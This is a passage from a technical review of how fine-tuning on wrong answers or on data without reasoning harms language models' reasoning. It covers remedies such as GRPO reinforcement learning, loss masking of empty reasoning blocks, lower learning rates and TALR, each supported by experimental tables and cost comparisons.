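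There are two reasons to expect slower recovery elsewhere. First, all the training used adapters, so the original weights stayed frozen and still contained whatever the model had learned before. Second, the model could already solve these problems before the experiments. When Sheikh taught it a new skill, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7 within a token limit, the strong updates on instructions cut accuracy to below 0.5%, whether or not the training had repeated its solutions. The recovery tests didn't cover this skill.

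Mixing in a little first-stage data prevented most of the damage in a gentler second stage of 60 updates. When two of the 32 examples in each batch came from the first stage, the drilled copy's extra loss fell from 13.1 points to 1.1. Sheikh didn't try this with the strong updates.

### Reinforcement learning after corrupted solutions

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, collected 601 failed attempts by OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, to solve GSM8K problems, and found six common types of error in them. They then wrote a program to insert the same types of error into correct solutions.

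In one problem, two thirds of a class have brown eyes, half of those students have black hair, and 6 students have both. The correct solution computes 6 × 2 = 12 and then 12 × 3/2 = 18. The program can corrupt it in six ways:

| Error | Changed step | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 6 × 2 = 10.41722 | 15.626 |
| Invented number | 8 × 2 = 16 | 24 |
| Wrong operation | 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 | 72 |
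| Right kind of step, wrong number from the problem or solution | 2 × 3/2 = 3 | 3 |
| Unnecessary step | 6 × 2 × 6 = 72 | 108 |
| Forgotten step | 12 × 3 = 36 | 36 |

The program carried each wrong number through the remaining steps. Misra and colleagues also varied the share of corrupted solutions from 10% to 100% and placed the error in either the first or the last equation. Some datasets had wrong steps followed by the right final answer, and others had right steps followed by a wrong final answer. In total, there were 360 corrupted datasets and one clean one.

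The fine-tuned models had two attempts at each test problem and needed only one right answer. They solved 43.6% of the problems after clean training and an average of 13.8% when every training solution was corrupted. The untuned model had solved 22.0% with a single attempt, so training on fully corrupted data seems to have made it worse. After training on the most harmful dataset, the model solved almost none of the problems.

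All six error types lowered accuracy steadily as their share increased, though invented numbers lowered it most slowly. Errors in the first equation did more harm than errors in the last one. Right steps followed by a wrong final answer did the most harm, and wrong steps followed by the right answer did the least. But the test scored only the final answer, and solutions with mismatched answers train a model to give final answers that contradict its steps. Natural failed attempts, which did much less harm in earlier experiments, usually give the answer that their steps lead to.

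Misra and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to every model, using a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts a problem eight times, and a program gives each attempt a reward $r_i$, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The method compares each reward with the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If two of the eight attempts are right, each right attempt has an $A_i$ of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

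After reinforcement learning, accuracy was about 60% regardless of what share of the solutions had been corrupted. The model first fine-tuned on clean data reached 60.7%, and the worst of the 360 fine-tuned on corrupted datasets scored only 1.8 points lower. Misra and colleagues break down results by error type only before reinforcement learning, so we can't rank the six types by how well it repaired their damage. But because the largest gap was so small, none of the types can have left much damage on GSM8K.

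This is different from the recovery of the drilled model. The reinforcement learning used the full GSM8K training set with correct answers and ran for up to 40,000 steps, and the models ended far above the 43.6% that clean fine-tuning alone had achieved. That training could have taught them to solve these problems even if the corrupted solutions had erased everything they knew. The experiment therefore shows that a model trained on wrong solutions can still learn to reason later, but not that its earlier reasoning survived. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data*, however, found that wrong-answer data held back later reinforcement learning.

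The corrupted solutions may do so little lasting harm because the model mainly needs their layout. Reinforcement learning without any prior fine-tuning reached only 35.0%, and the model's solutions were badly formatted. When the model was first fine-tuned on eight three-line examples with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, reinforcement learning reached 69.3%, which is better than after training on thousands of correct solutions. A model that can't format its answers properly will rarely earn a reward, and examples with false sums can still teach it the format.

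### Leaving the empty block out of the loss

Developers can also prevent some of the damage during fine-tuning itself. If the data has no reasoning, they can put an empty reasoning block in each response but leave it out of the loss. For a response with tokens $r_1, r_2, \dots$ to a prompt $P$, the masked loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}=-\frac{\sum_j m_j\log p(r_j\mid P,r_1,\dots,r_{j-1})}{\sum_j m_j}$$

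where $m_j$ is 0 for tokens in the empty block and 1 for the rest. In the baker's problem, the response would consist of an opening marker, a closing marker, "19" and an end marker. With the two block markers masked, the model learns only to write "19" and stop when it finds an empty block already in place.

Twist and colleagues tested this on their chemistry data, first masking only the block and then masking the question as well. They also tried filling the block with short reasoning traces written by GPT-5-mini. Each cell shows the valid reasoning rate followed by accuracy, both in percent. "Ordinary training" uses each model's default format for responses without reasoning.

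| Test and model | Ordinary training | Block masked | Block and question masked | Teacher's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, Qwen3-8B | 0 / 54 | 81 / 43 | 83 / 45 | 99 / 51 |
| Chemistry, Olmo-3-7B | 59 / 20 | 62 / 21 | 71 / 32 | 24 / 11 |
| Chemistry, Llama-R1-8B | 0 / 55 | 62 / 42 | 54 / 39 | 98 / 55 |
| Chemistry, Nemotron-7B | 0 / 54 | 75 / 44 | 82 / 50 | 98 / 45 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 60 / 80 | 100 / 97 | 100 / 97 | 100 / 97 |
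| GSM8K, Olmo-3-7B | 45 / 41 | 69 / 65 | 53 / 50 | 22 / 21 |
| GSM8K, Llama-R1-8B | 59 / 70 | 100 / 72 | 99 / 78 | 100 / 68 |
| GSM8K, Nemotron-7B | 99 / 92 | 100 / 95 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 93 |

Masking prevented all of Qwen3-8B's losses on GSM8K. It also preserved most of the model's reasoning on chemistry, but chemistry accuracy was 9 to 11 points lower than after ordinary training, mostly because of unfinished traces. With only the block masked, 81.4% of Qwen3-8B's chemistry responses had valid reasoning, and 52.5% of those were correct. These correct responses made up 42.7% of all responses, and total accuracy was 42.8%, so almost none of the other responses, nearly all of which were unfinished, were correct.

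Masking the empty blocks restored Llama-R1-8B's reasoning blocks on GSM8K but did not fully restore its accuracy, which was 86% before fine-tuning. The model's reasoning steps therefore still got worse, as they had without masking.

Olmo-3-7B did worst with the teacher's traces. Masking helped it on GSM8K but still left it more than 30 points below its original score. On the programming tasks, valid reasoning stayed above 87% for all four models with each of these methods.

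### Making smaller changes to the model

A lower learning rate makes each update smaller, which can preserve abilities the new data doesn't cover. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), the untuned model scored 73.9% on IFEval. Its score fell to 54.4% after ordinary fine-tuning at one learning rate, but only to 68.9% at a quarter of that rate. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, training at the lower rate lowered scores by less than a point.

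Sheikh's results suggest that the size of each update matters more than the total amount of training. After 20 strong updates, the drilled model had lost 36.2 points more than the once-trained one, but after 60 updates at a third of the learning rate, it had lost only 13.1 points more. Small updates don't always protect reasoning, however. Qwen3-8B quickly stopped producing valid traces on chemistry at all three learning rates that Twist and colleagues tried.

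Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, also found that a smaller learning rate could preserve much of a model's general ability with similar results in the new subject. For cases where this isn't enough, they propose Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR), which gives less weight to tokens that surprise the model. The version in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies each token's loss $\ell_t$ by

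$$w_t=\max\left(e^{-\ell_t/\tau},\,0.01\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the median of the average losses of the responses in the batch. Training treats $w_t$ as a constant, so the model can't lower its loss by changing $w_t$.

This could reduce the effect of an isolated mistake in a worked solution. In the failed solution to the sugar problem, suppose again that the mistaken 3 has a probability of 0.05 and the other 29 tokens have 0.9 each. The average loss is 0.20. If $\tau$ has the same value, the mistaken 3 gets the minimum weight of 0.01 and the others get 0.59 each. The mistake's share of the total push then falls from about a quarter to about half a percent.

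TALR should help less with bare wrong answers. Suppose every response in the batch is "18", with a probability of 0.001, followed by an end marker with a probability of 0.9. The average loss is now 3.5, so $\tau$ is also 3.5 and "18" keeps a weight of 0.14. When every answer is surprising, $\tau$ rises, so the method reduces their weight less than it would if only a few were surprising.

Lin and colleagues found that TALR balanced new and old abilities better than several other methods, though none removed the trade-off. The later *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) compared TALR with ordinary fine-tuning and a small learning rate by training Qwen3-4B on Galician. In this experiment, TALR did no better than simply lowering the learning rate. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's average on four general tests by 14.3 points, a small learning rate by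 0.7 and TALR by 0.9. In head-to-head comparisons with the untuned model on Galician, the small learning rate and TALR both scored 77.5%, against 89.0% for ordinary fine-tuning.

Diao and colleagues developed a related method that uses entropy, instead of the training token's probability, to reduce the weight of tokens where the model is confident about what comes next. This would give little weight to wrong answers that contradict a confident prediction, but also to corrections of the model's confident mistakes.

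### What the remedies cost

The cheapest remedies need no new data, but they don't all address the same kind of damage:

| Remedy | Main cost | Tested against |
|---|---|---|
| Open the reasoning block for the model | Longer responses | Everyday instructions and bare answers |
| Retrain briefly on the model's own reasoning | 160 checked solutions, or 640 chat responses with reasoning | Everyday instructions and bare answers |
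| Mix in earlier training data | Access to that data, and a sixteenth of each batch | Everyday instructions |
| Use a new solution each time a problem comes up | Eight correct solutions per problem instead of one | Everyday instructions and bare answers |
| Mask the empty block | 4 to 16 points of chemistry accuracy in three of four models | Correct answers without reasoning traces |
| Add a teacher's traces | One or two requests to another model per example | Correct answers without reasoning traces |
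| Lower the learning rate or use TALR | Often slower or weaker learning of the new task | Ordinary fine-tuning data |
| Apply reinforcement learning | Problems with reliable answers, and about 2.9 GPU-hours per run for a model with one billion parameters | Deliberately corrupted solutions |

In the experiment by Misra and colleagues, the fine-tuning took about 1.9 GPU-hours, so reinforcement learning more than doubled the computing time. Reinforcement learning also requires correct answers to reward, which someone with a faulty answer key may not have.

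Adding a teacher's reasoning traces could make wrong answers more harmful. Twist and colleagues gave the teacher, GPT-5-mini, each question with its answer and asked it to explain how to reach that answer. If the answer were wrong, the teacher might write a convincing justification for it, and the model being fine-tuned would train on bad reasoning as well as the wrong answer.

Masking the block would still let the wrong answers count fully toward the loss, and discarding wrong answers wouldn't address the missing reasoning. Stopping training early can preserve truthfulness, but Schreiber and Goldstein didn't test how it affects reasoning.

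Masking could still help measure the effect of wrong answers. A researcher could train one model on bare wrong answers and a matched control on bare right ones, with the empty reasoning block masked in both. If both models kept reasoning but the first scored lower on unrelated problems, a missing reasoning block could not explain the difference.
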